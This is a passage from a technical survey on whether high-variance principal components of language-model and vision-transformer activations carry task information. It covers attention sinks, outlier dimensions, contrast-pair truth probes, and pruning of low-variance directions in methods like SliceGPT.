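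Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers to identify the sentiment, news topic or emotion of a text from Llama's activations. Their average accuracy was 86.4% both with the full activations and with PC1 removed, even though removing PC1 increases the model's loss by 2 nats. With PC1 alone, accuracy was 38.4%, compared with about 35% for guessing if all classes were equally common.

Llama uses PC1 well before the middle layer, which fits the account of attention sinks. Removing the PC1 component from the output of one early feed-forward block raised the loss from 2.600 to 10.910. Restoring PC1 at the middle layer lowered the loss only to 10.819, because the layers in between had already run without PC1. Qwen behaved the same way, but in GPT-2 and the Gemma models no single block tested was as important.

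*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) offers further evidence from GPT-2 that the massive values serve other tokens. Replacing the first token's activation with an approximation did unusual damage to the model's output in the layers where that token's norm is large, even though the approximation was close in relative terms. The paper suggests that the large direction at the first position matters for predictions at other positions but not for the prediction made there. (Delisle and Tan's main concern is how PC1 distorts the evaluation of sparse autoencoders, which a later section takes up.)

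### What Qwen leaves open

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the position average undid about 68% of the damage. Loss fell from 8.443 to 4.437, still 1.86 nats above the unedited model, so perplexity was more than six times as high. The position average undid about 65% of the damage in Pythia-160M, 74% in Pythia-1.4B and 26% in Pythia-6.9B.

This may not be evidence that PC1 carries information about the text in these models, because the experiment would damage the model even if every massive value were the same. Suppose a model puts a massive value on the first full stop, which is the ninth token in one text and the fourteenth in another. The average for position nine combines massive and ordinary values, so it is much too small for the first text, where the ninth token is a sink, and too large for the second, where it isn't.

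The other measurements fit this explanation. Without the first position, PC1 stayed dominant only in Qwen, Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B. About 1.3% of the tokens in Delisle and Tan's data are the first in their text. Tokens with very large norms made up 1.4% of all tokens in GPT-2, but 1.9% in Qwen and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B, so Qwen and Pythia-1.4B must have some at other positions.

A better test for Qwen would replace each token's PC1 coefficient with one of two averages, one for tokens with massive activations and one for all other tokens. If loss returned to 2.578, the PC1 coefficient would be effectively constant across massive tokens, although their positions vary between texts. Sun and colleagues ran a similar experiment on LLaMA2-7B, which also has massive values at the first full stop or line break, and found that replacing these values with their averages largely preserved performance.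 But they changed only the massive values, and Delisle and Tan report no such test for Qwen.

If loss stayed high, smaller differences along PC1, among ordinary tokens or among massive ones, would probably affect the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan tried to predict several quantities from PC1 with a straight-line fit. In Qwen, the fit explained 4% of the variation in the model's uncertainty about the next token, 19% in token position, and essentially none in token frequency. These low figures don't rule out a signal among ordinary tokens, because the massive tokens lie so far from the rest that they largely determine the fitted line.

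Even a perfectly constant value would carry some information about the text in such a model, because its position shows where the first full stop is. But this is very little information for a direction with 99.9% of the variance.

### Outlier dimensions and token frequency

Outlier dimensions are a separate source of large variance. Their values are unusually large at most tokens, while massive activations appear at only a few. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which were the coordinates with massive activations.

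In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) disabled two outlier dimensions in BERT-base, 308 and 381, by setting 48 of the model's 110 million parameters to zero. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Disabling two random dimensions left accuracy at 84.5%.

In both dimensions, the size of a token's coordinate correlated with the token's frequency in the training data much more strongly than in random dimensions. Disabling the dimensions made BERT predict common tokens too often and rare ones not often enough. It also removed the pattern in which many tokens attend to special tokens and punctuation, so outlier dimensions also contribute to attention sinks.

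Frequency doesn't fully explain what these dimensions do. For dimension 381, the correlation with frequency was strongest in the middle layers, where disabling the dimension also did the most damage. But for dimension 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, while disabling the dimension harmed word prediction most in the later ones. Puccetti and colleagues found no outlier dimensions in two transformers trained on proteins and audio, and suggest that their vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens may be the reason, though those models also differ from BERT in many other ways.

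More recent models have similar dimensions in their last layer. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that they push the model towards predicting frequent tokens, and that the other dimensions together can outweigh them when the context calls for a different one. This is useful for the task, because a common word is a good guess when the context offers little help. It is also more informative than the constant in an attention sink, since it distinguishes one token from another. But the frequency of a word is the same in every text, so it reveals little about what a particular text means. (After fine-tuning, outlier dimensions can carry much more specific task information, as the next section describes.)

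Token frequency may also affect PC1. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a rank correlation of about 0.54 between token frequency and the size of the PC1 coefficient, but a straight-line fit explained only 0.2% of the variation in log frequency. The difference probably arises because a rank correlation doesn't depend on how far the massive tokens are from the others. If so, PC1 in this model combines a huge constant at a few tokens with a much smaller frequency signal at the others, and its eigenvalue reflects almost entirely the constant.

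### Register tokens in vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In some of these models, a few tokens have very large norms, typically in uniform areas of background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) proposed adding extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. Models trained with registers did not have these outliers among their patch tokens.

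In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) achieved the same effect without retraining. They found that fewer than ten neurons in OpenCLIP seemed to produce the outlier patches. They added a blank token to the input, copied each of these neurons' highest activation to it, and set the neurons to zero everywhere else. The large norms moved to the added token. When they set the neurons to zero without moving the activations elsewhere, accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%, so this model also depends on having large values somewhere.

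Delisle and Tan applied the method to DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. PC1 held 96% of the variance across patches in the original model. Moving the activity of 50 neurons to a register token reduced this to 4%, the same as in a version trained with registers. Moving the activity of only two neurons reduced it to 76%. The large values still existed in the register, but the covariance included only the patches. This is similar to leaving the first token out of Llama's spectrum. In a larger DINOv2 model, Jiang and colleagues found that moving the outliers left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 86.3% and slightly improved the labelling of objects within images.

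Researchers disagree about whether the outlier tokens carry as little content as the sinks in language models. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* interpreted them as places where the model collects information about the whole image. In support, Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on the activation of a single DINOv2 token, which reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet with an outlier token, compared with 73.3% with an ordinary patch at the centre of the image. Sun and colleagues argue that registers are constant biases. When they replaced every register activation in every layer with its average over 10,000 images, the largest model's accuracy stayed at 87.0%.

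Both results can be true, because they measure different kinds of relevance. Jiang and colleagues showed that the tokens contain information that predicts the image's class, while Sun and colleagues showed that the network doesn't need that information to classify the image. Neither result shows that the information lies along PC1, since the classifier had access to the token's whole activation, including its low-variance directions.

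## When do a language model's top directions carry the task?

On ordinary text, a language model's largest eigenvalue often comes from massive activations at a few tokens and carries almost no task information. The top directions carry much more task information after researchers fine-tune a model on a single task, or when they record its activations on texts that differ in little besides the property of interest, because little else varies in either setting.

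### Classifying with a single coordinate

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, tested whether one outlier dimension could replace the whole activation for classifying texts. They fine-tuned eight small language models on five two-way classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark. For each model and task, they recorded one activation per text and picked the coordinate with the highest variance. They tried 201 thresholds around that coordinate's average, kept the one that best separated the two classes on training data, and applied it to new texts.

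The table shows accuracy averaged over the five tasks and the reported average relative loss, which is the drop in accuracy as a share of the full model's accuracy.

| Model | Full model | Highest-variance coordinate | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 2.85% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 6.12% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% | 7.48% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% | 11.44% |
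| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% | 12.58% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 16.33% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% | 19.12% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 19.23% |

Relative loss makes the weaker results look better than they are, because guessing gets about half the answers right on some of these tasks. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.1% with the full activation to 69.7% with only the top coordinate. That is a relative loss of 23%, but it is about half of BERT's advantage over guessing. The coordinate with the fifth-highest variance had a relative loss of only 0.56%, so the highest-variance coordinate was not the most useful one for this task.

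The three Pythia models show no steady trend with size, and Rudman and colleagues did not test very large models. Results also varied by task within a model. Pythia-410M's accuracy did not drop on QNLI, but it fell from 71.9% to 47.7% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

Fine-tuning probably explains much of the success, because it pushes the two class averages apart. Under full neural collapse, any coordinate in which the two averages differed would classify perfectly, and the coordinates with the widest gaps would have the most variance. This would help explain the strong correlation Rudman and colleagues found between a coordinate's variance and its accuracy. It also means that the top coordinate need not be the only one that predicts the label. A threshold tests only whether a coordinate predicts the label, so it does not show that the top coordinate's value drives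 the model's decisions, as they conclude.

Fine-tuning tends to reuse coordinates that were already large. GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning. Rudman and colleagues ran the threshold test only on fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show that these coordinates held task information before fine-tuning. Puccetti and colleagues had linked such coordinates in BERT to token frequency.

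### Pairs of texts that differ in truth

Researchers can also bring a property into the top directions by choosing the texts, without changing the model. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) did this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find out, without labels, whether a model represents a statement as true. They gave the model each yes-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so exactly one version was true.

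A simple model shows why this helps. Let c be what the two versions share, a the effect of ending in "Yes" rather than "No", and τ the effect of being true. Let t be +1 if "Yes" is the right answer and −1 if "No" is. The activation is then c + a + tτ for the "Yes" version and c − a − tτ for the "No" version.

1. Subtracting one from the other gives 2a + 2tτ. The shared content c cancels.
2. The term 2a is the same for every pair, so subtracting the average difference removes it. (Burns and colleagues centre the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, which has the same effect.)
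3. If the right answers are evenly split, what remains is 2tτ plus noise. Its covariance is a spiked model with a single added direction, so PC1 points along τ.

For example, suppose the question's subject matter gives the activations a variance of 100 along one direction, while truth moves them by ±1 along another. In the original activations, truth contributes 1% as much variance as subject matter. In the differences, subject matter contributes no variance and truth contributes a variance of 4.

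Burns and colleagues classified each question by the sign of its difference along PC1. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, this was right 70.1% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and a classifier trained on labels gave 83.7%. The classes were balanced, so PC1 achieved about 60% of the improvement over guessing that labels made possible. (The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so they scored whichever way of assigning the two answers was more accurate.)

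In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) got a similar result without subtracting pairs. They wrote true and false statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so that sentence structure and topic hardly varied. They recorded the residual stream at the full stop. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, the top two principal components separated true statements from false ones.

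Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the network uses such directions, but they computed the directions from labels instead of using principal components. One was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements about cities, and the other was learned by logistic regression from the same statements. The two were about equally good at classifying statements about Spanish vocabulary. But when they shifted the 13B model's activations for false vocabulary statements along the mean difference, the output moved 77% of the way to the model's output for true statements, compared with 13% for the logistic regression direction. Two directions can therefore predict truth about equally well and still have very different effects on the output.

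### When something else differs too

The argument for contrast pairs assumes that only truth remains after the subtraction. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested a case where another feature also remains in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They asked the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. PC1 of the differences separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

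The inserted word can affect the difference within a pair only if it changes how the model represents the contrast between the two answers, because both members end in the same word and anything it adds equally to both cancels. Call that effect β, and let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The centred difference is now 2tτ + 2wβ. If τ and β are at right angles, the two eigenvalues are 4|τ|² and 4|β|², and PC1 lies along the longer vector. When β is longer, the activations still carry truth. In a plot of the top three components, Farquhar and colleagues could still see the reviews grouping by sentiment, but less prominently than by the inserted word.

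A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When the prompt randomly included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or its opposite, PC1 predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that PC1 may only have tracked whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. Subtler distractions had less effect. In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice deliberately giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and PC1 still mostly predicted the correct topic.

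The main method in Burns and colleagues' paper, contrast-consistent search (CCS), was meant to avoid this problem. It looks for a direction that assigns the two answers probabilities adding up to one, since only one of them is true. But Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy this requirement perfectly. They also found that CCS and PC1 agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Schouten and Bloem (2025) suggest in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that this happens because CCS also rewards confident predictions, which pulls it towards directions with high variance.

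Whether PC1 carries truth can depend on which token the analyst records. Schouten and Bloem took the differences at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, once at the answer and once at the full stop right after it. The table shows how accurately the principal components of these differences classified six of the nine datasets. The last column gives the accuracy of the best of the top five components.

| Dataset | PC1 at the answer | PC1 at the full stop | Best at the full stop |
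|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish translations | 98% | 99% | PC1, 99% |
| City locations | 99% | 51% | PC2, 97% |
| Number comparisons | 100% | 56% | PC4, 94% |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 53% | PC2, 92% |
| IMDb film reviews | 87% | 87% | PC1, 87% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 54% | 49% | PC5, 65% |

Using labels to pick the best of five inflates the last column slightly, and the COPA figure could be partly luck, but luck can't explain a jump from 51% to 97%. At both tokens, the model clearly represented whether a city was in a given country, but at the later token another difference within the pairs had more variance.

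Schouten and Bloem look for the direction along which the two members of a pair take the most strongly opposite values, rather than ranking directions by variance alone. At the full stop, their method reached 99% on cities, 93% on number comparisons and 93% on Amazon reviews without using labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the same problem by grouping the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, which removes prominent differences between clusters.

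Neither remedy guarantees that the remaining direction represents truth. The COPA dataset contains questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. On COPA, the top direction from Schouten and Bloem's method tracked whether an event was pleasant or unpleasant, because the two options often differed in pleasantness as well as correctness. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time.

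### Principal components against mean differences

With labeled examples, an analyst can look for a property's direction directly, whether or not that property has the most variance. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding a direction for a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma-2 models. It tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, with 144 training examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues found that the difference between the two halves' average activations was among the best methods for detecting a concept in new text.

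Their PCA baseline takes only the examples that express the concept, subtracts their average, and computes PC1 of what remains. If every token in those examples expressed the concept equally strongly, this subtraction would remove the concept completely. Some tokens express it more than others, but PC1 may instead capture larger, unrelated differences between tokens. The comparison is therefore a good reason not to use PC1 of a set of similar texts as a concept direction, but it doesn't test PCA on carefully matched pairs.

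Taking differences helps only if the pairs are matched. Linear artificial tomography, another method in AxBench, pairs activations at random, subtracts one from the other, scales each difference to length one and takes PC1. Without the scaling, differences between independent activations have exactly twice the original covariance, and so the same eigenvectors. The two members of each of Burns and colleagues' pairs share almost all their content, so subtraction removes that content and changes the eigenvectors.

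### Format, style and tone

Some top directions affect a model's output without determining what most people would call its answer. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) recorded LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's activations at the last token of multiple-choice science questions. At layer 12, where the activations change sharply from one layer to the next, they replaced each prompt's coefficient along the first principal component with the average, then had the model reply. The reply kept its meaning in 87% of cases. Template wording, such as "Sure! Here is the response", changed in 62% of cases, other phrasing changed in another 21%, and the remaining 17% of replies were identical to the original.

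Removing the top three components had a larger effect. In the example shown, the model discussed each option in turn instead of going straight to a conclusion. Removing the top ten changed little more. The same edits at layers 6 and 20 left the final answers unchanged, so the effect of removing high-variance components depended on the layer.

Whether PC1 is task-relevant here depends on what counts as the task. It is relevant to next-token prediction, the language model's training objective, because the network uses it to predict the opening words of a reply. For someone who wants the right answer to a science question, though, PC1 mostly controls presentation. This result may partly come from measuring activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes how its reply will begin.

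*Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) deliberately selects for style. It samples 30 answers to the same prompt, takes the top two principal components of their activations, and uses a language-based judge to label these as stylistic axes. Fixing the prompt removes much of the variation in subject matter, so differences in style make up a larger share of what remains. Activations from the same model on 30 different prompts would probably have quite different top components.

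In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) scored 636 short sentences on a scale from −5 (despair and self-blame) to +5 (compassion and peace). Zhao then used regression to find the direction that best predicted the score in each of five models. This direction held only 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, but that was more than any of 500 random directions held in the same model.

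That comparison uses a low baseline. The variance shares of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to 100%, so a random direction in a model with d coordinates holds 1/d of the variance on average. This gives 0.26% for MiniLM's 384 coordinates and 0.049% for Qwen2.5-3B's 2,048, matching the averages Zhao measured for the lowest- and highest-dimensional models. The learned directions in these two models therefore had about 6 and 99 times the average variance. This shows that they were prominent, but not that they were outlier eigenvectors or even close to PC1.

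The direction was still important for predicting the score. In Qwen2.5-3B, the regression explained 78% of the variation in the score, but only 27% when it was retrained with the direction removed. Removing a direction learned from shuffled scores left the figure at 78%. In another model, BGE, removing the direction lowered the figure from 79% to 50%, so other directions also held much of the information. Even though the dataset was written to vary along this one scale, more than 95% of the activation variance lay in other directions. Unlike Marks and Tegmark's templates, Zhao's sentences also differed in wording, subject and structure.

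### A network with few irrelevant inputs

Fixed templates and matched pairs remove irrelevant variation from the data, but some scientific problems have very little to begin with. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, including binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. The inputs were the number of protons, the number of neutrons and the property to predict, so the networks had nothing like the brightness of a photograph or the first token of a text to encode.

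To test whether the network's principal components were meaningful, they kept only the first few at a given layer, set the rest to zero and ran the remaining layers. A relatively small number of components recovered most of the accuracy in predicting binding energy. They didn't retrain the network after removing the other components, so this is better evidence than RMT-KD's final accuracy that the retained directions already held the information needed for the prediction.

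Kitouni and colleagues then compared the principal components of the second-to-last layer with terms in physicists' formulas. They number the components from zero. PC0 resembled the volume term, the part of binding energy that grows in proportion to the total number of protons and neutrons. PC6 resembled the pairing term, which depends on whether the numbers of protons and neutrons are odd or even. PC4 had a staircase pattern like the one nuclear shell theory predicts around "magic numbers" of protons or neutrons, at which nuclei are especially stable.

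This ordering makes sense for a network that predicts a quantity. The second-to-last layer feeds the output through a linear map, so a large trend in binding energy can produce a large trend in the activations, while a small correction needs only a small one. Keeping only PC0 would lose these small corrections, which are real physics. Some resemblance is likely by chance when many components are searched for the best match to several known terms, but the staircase is distinctive enough that chance explains it poorly.

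Kitouni and colleagues warn that PCA can also produce "phantom oscillations", waves that appear in the principal components of smoothly changing data even when the data contain no waves. The network's representations of proton and neutron numbers formed a helix, which looks like a wave from the side, so it could be such an artifact. Two findings suggest it is not. The helix appeared only in networks that had learned binding energy, and changing its length or radius changed the predictions in ways that matched terms in the physicists' formula.

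### What the dataset contributes

The dependence on data has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a model represents each feature f of a text by adding a vector e_f, multiplied by the feature's value in that text. If the features are uncorrelated and their vectors are at right angles, each vector is an eigenvector of the activation covariance, with eigenvalue

λ_f = s_f² |e_f|²,

where s_f² is the variance of the feature in the dataset. The model determines the length of e_f, and the analyst's choice of texts determines s_f². In a set of statements that is half true and half false, with truth coded as ±1, s_f² is 1. If 90% of the statements are true, it is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. The eigenvalue for truth falls by 64%, although the model represents truth exactly as before.

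Marks and Tegmark used only numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine in statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", because LLaMA-13B places small numbers much further apart than large ones. The size of the numbers dominated the top components when the range went down to one. When they recorded activations at the last word of a statement instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped the statements by that word, such as "China", whether or not they were true.

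The model matters just as much. On the same number comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 grouped statements by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13B model separated true from false, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". Only the 70B model separated true from false along the same direction for both comparisons.

A spectrum therefore describes a model and a dataset together. A claim that PC1 represents truth, or that some other direction is unimportant, is incomplete without the model, layer, token and texts. If a feature never varies in the recorded texts, s_f² is zero and so is its eigenvalue, however strongly the model represents it. An engineer who recorded a model only on English film reviews and discarded the low-variance directions could remove much of the model's information about Spanish vocabulary.

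## Is the rest of the spectrum only noise?

The rest of the spectrum is not only noise, because networks use low-variance directions to produce correct answers. A language model can become much worse at predicting text when engineers delete only the 30% of directions with the lowest variance, but at least one model kept almost all of its accuracy on multiple-choice questions after losing the lowest 10%.

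In image classifiers, an SVM could extract class information from low-variance components of the activations. That result did not show whether the network itself used the information. Testing this requires a task whose solution the experimenter knows in advance.

### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann designed such a task in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They trained a small network to produce two outputs from 32 binary inputs. One output copied a single input. The other gave the parity of four other inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The remaining inputs were irrelevant. Parity is harder than copying because changing any one of the four inputs changes the answer, so no input is informative without the other three.

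The network learned both features perfectly, including on inputs it had not seen in training. But in the second-to-last layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same experiments. In a plot of the top two principal components, the activations formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature had no clear effect on the plot, so someone who saw only the plot would conclude that the network had learned to copy one input.

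Lampinen and colleagues then kept only the top few components and measured the network's accuracy. With two components, it got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they dropped the top components instead, accuracy held up better on the hard feature than on the easy one.

They also tested whether the network used both directions. For each feature, they took the difference between the typical activation when the feature was present and when it was absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. A large enough shift along either feature's direction reversed every answer about that feature and none about the other, although this did not hold for extremely large shifts along the hard feature's direction. Both directions are therefore task-relevant in both senses, even though one has about ten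 times the variance of the other.

Smaller shifts were enough to reverse the hard answers because the hard feature has lower variance. If both features are present half the time, a tenfold difference in variance puts the two values of the hard feature about 3.2 times closer together (the square root of 10) than those of the other feature. To give both answers equal confidence, the output layer needs weights about 3.2 times as large along the hard direction, which makes up for the lower variance.

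This experiment is evidence against studying only the top two or three components. It is weaker evidence about the bulk, because a direction with 5% of the variance may well be an outlier. In a layer of 100 neurons, the average direction has 1%. But when Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on more and more easy features, the hard feature moved into lower and lower components. Its rank depended on what else the network had to compute, even though its role in producing the output stayed the same.

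### Why the easy feature gets more variance

The order of learning explains part of the gap in variance between the two features. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was getting better at the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

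The other reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute the parity of two inputs as "at least one is on, but not both", or as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". These methods have different intermediate steps, and the neurons that carry out those steps respond to particular combinations of inputs instead of the parity itself. Much of the variance produced by computing a hard feature therefore doesn't track the feature's value.

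Lampinen and colleagues counted this variance by measuring how much of the activations they could predict from every possible combination of the hard feature's inputs. A large gap in variance remained between easy and hard features. When they also trained the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard feature had slightly more variance than the easy one.

How often a feature occurs also affects how much variance it explains. Features present in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, though the network learned all of them perfectly. Some of this difference comes from the dataset effect described in the previous section, since a rare feature varies less even if the network represents it just as strongly.

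The number of possible answers had a similar effect in transformers trained to answer questions about sentences. Near the output, a noun's identity accounted for much more variance than whether it was singular or plural. Neither feature was more important to the task, since the network had to report both.

The preference for easy features has exceptions, so a feature's variance doesn't reliably indicate its difficulty either. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of image network to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour, the easiest to learn, accounted for the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape, the hardest, accounted for the most in ResNets. In a different task, with three objects per image and only two possible answers per question, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape even in ResNets. In the original parity experiment,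 the preference reversed slightly when the researchers combined the Adam optimiser with moderate dropout and trained until the network stopped improving.

### Keeping or removing the top directions of a language model

Language models compute far more than two features, and nobody has a list of them. But researchers can remove part of the spectrum and measure what the model loses.

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried this on two families of open models. They either removed the top eigenvectors or kept only those, then tested the models on SciQ, a set of science questions with four answer choices each. The table gives the accuracy of four of the six models.

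| Model | Unedited | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

Removing the top 50 directions changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Keeping only those 50 left accuracy not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

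Removing directions is a more informative test than keeping only a few. Almost any 10 directions out of thousands would probably be too few to run a language model, and Li and colleagues don't report results for 10 random ones. But if the top 50 directions held most of the task information, removing them should have done serious damage. However, SciQ only requires the model to rank four answers. A direction that makes common words more likely in every context could help predict text but have little effect on that ranking.

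In the same models, changes in the spectrum during training can be misleading. Li and colleagues found that variance first collapsed onto a few directions, then spread out over many, and later concentrated in the top directions again. Accuracy on factual questions rose most during this last phase, but the removal test suggests that knowledge was not moving into the top directions, at least for SciQ.

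Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, projected the activations at blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2 onto their top components, discarded the rest, and measured the effect on text prediction instead.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| all 768 | 100% | 47 |

Massive activations inflate these variance percentages, so the tripling of perplexity after discarding a thousandth of the variance is weaker evidence against the popular reading than it looks. In GPT-2, one token per text accounts for nearly all of PC1's dominance. Suppose the difference between this token and the others makes up 90% of the total variance. Keeping 95% of the total then keeps only half of the remaining variance, which distinguishes ordinary tokens from one another. Keeping 99% loses a tenth of it, and keeping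 99.9% loses a hundredth.

With this correction, it makes sense that 8 directions were too few. The result for 256 directions is still surprising, because under the same assumption the discarded directions held only about 1% of the variation among ordinary tokens.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Each block after the first ran on activations that earlier projections had changed, so the errors accumulated. Salfati fitted the components on 8,192 tokens and measured perplexity on only 16 text samples. Salfati also works for a company, fraQtl AI Research, and wrote a companion paper arguing that storing numbers less precisely is a better way to compress part of a language model than removing directions. A threefold rise in perplexity is still unlikely to be an accident, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

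### Deleting the lowest-variance directions

If the low-variance directions were only noise, deleting them would do no harm. SliceGPT, a compression method that Ashkboos and colleagues published in 2024, deletes these directions. Unlike RMT-KD, it doesn't need retraining to repair the damage, so its results show more directly what the deleted directions contributed.

Rotating a transformer's residual stream doesn't change the model's output if the neighbouring weight matrices are adjusted to match. SliceGPT uses this property to rotate the stream so that its coordinates are the principal components, then deletes the coordinates with the smallest eigenvalues. The weight matrices lose the corresponding rows and columns, which makes the model smaller and faster.

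*Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) tested SliceGPT on five models, including Phi-3 Medium, whose residual stream has 5,120 coordinates. Deleting 10% of the directions lowered that model's average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks from 72.95% to 72.84%. Deleting 20% lowered it to 68.63%, and deleting 30% lowered it to 61.78%.

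The 10% result is the best evidence here that some low-variance directions are dispensable, but other measures are less favourable. Phi-3 Medium's perplexity rose from 4.30 to 6.38 with the same 10% deleted, so the model had lost something that didn't show up in its multiple-choice scores. Llama-3.2-3B lost more on tasks that required it to write out an answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 66.0% with 10% deleted and to 47.1% with 30% deleted.

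Ablation can do harm by removing a constant the model needs, as with the massive activations, but that is unlikely to explain the harm here. SliceGPT uses the uncentred matrix, so a direction at the bottom of its list has both low variance and an average close to zero, and deleting it can't remove a large constant.

Deleting only the lowest 30% of directions in Llama-3.2-3B raised perplexity from 11.76 to 57.17, so the model depends on those directions. The popular reading implies discarding the whole bulk, which is far more than 30%. In a model with a few dozen outliers among thousands of directions, the bulk would include almost all of them.

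### Weighting variance by sensitivity

Deleting a direction does more damage when the activations vary more along it and when the output is more sensitive to it. SliceGPT uses only the variation, while Thrash and colleagues combine both factors.

The analysis starts from two matrices, C and H. C is the uncentred activation matrix that SliceGPT uses. H records how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations. If one token's activation moves by a small amount δ, the model's predicted probabilities shift by approximately ½δᵀHδ, measured by the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). Averaging this H over many tokens gives the estimate.

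Deleting a direction u of length one moves an activation x by −(u·x)u. On average, and leaving out the factor of ½, the damage is then approximately

(uᵀCu)(uᵀHu).

The first bracket is the average squared activation along u, and the second is the sensitivity to moves along u. Suppose one direction has an average squared activation of 4 and a sensitivity of 0.1, while a second direction has an average squared activation of 1 and a sensitivity of 2. SliceGPT would delete the second direction first because its activations are smaller, but the estimated damage is 2 for the second direction and 0.4 for the first.

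Finding the best set of k directions to delete is harder than finding the best single one, so Thrash and colleagues use an approximation. For any two positive numbers a and b, the product ab is at most ¼(τa + b/τ)², and the two are equal for the right choice of τ. They therefore compute τC + H/τ for five values of τ and, for each value, take the eigenvectors with the k smallest eigenvalues as a candidate set. A larger τ gives more weight to activation size relative to sensitivity. They delete the candidate set with the least estimated damage.

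The table compares the two methods at equal numbers of deleted directions, the kind of control that RMT-KD lacked.

| Directions deleted | Phi-3 Medium accuracy, SliceGPT | Phi-3 Medium accuracy, weighted | Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, SliceGPT | Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.95% | 72.95% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| 10% | 72.84% | 72.56% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| 20% | 68.63% | 69.54% | 61.6% | 64.8% |
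| 30% | 61.78% | 64.90% | 47.1% | 51.1% |

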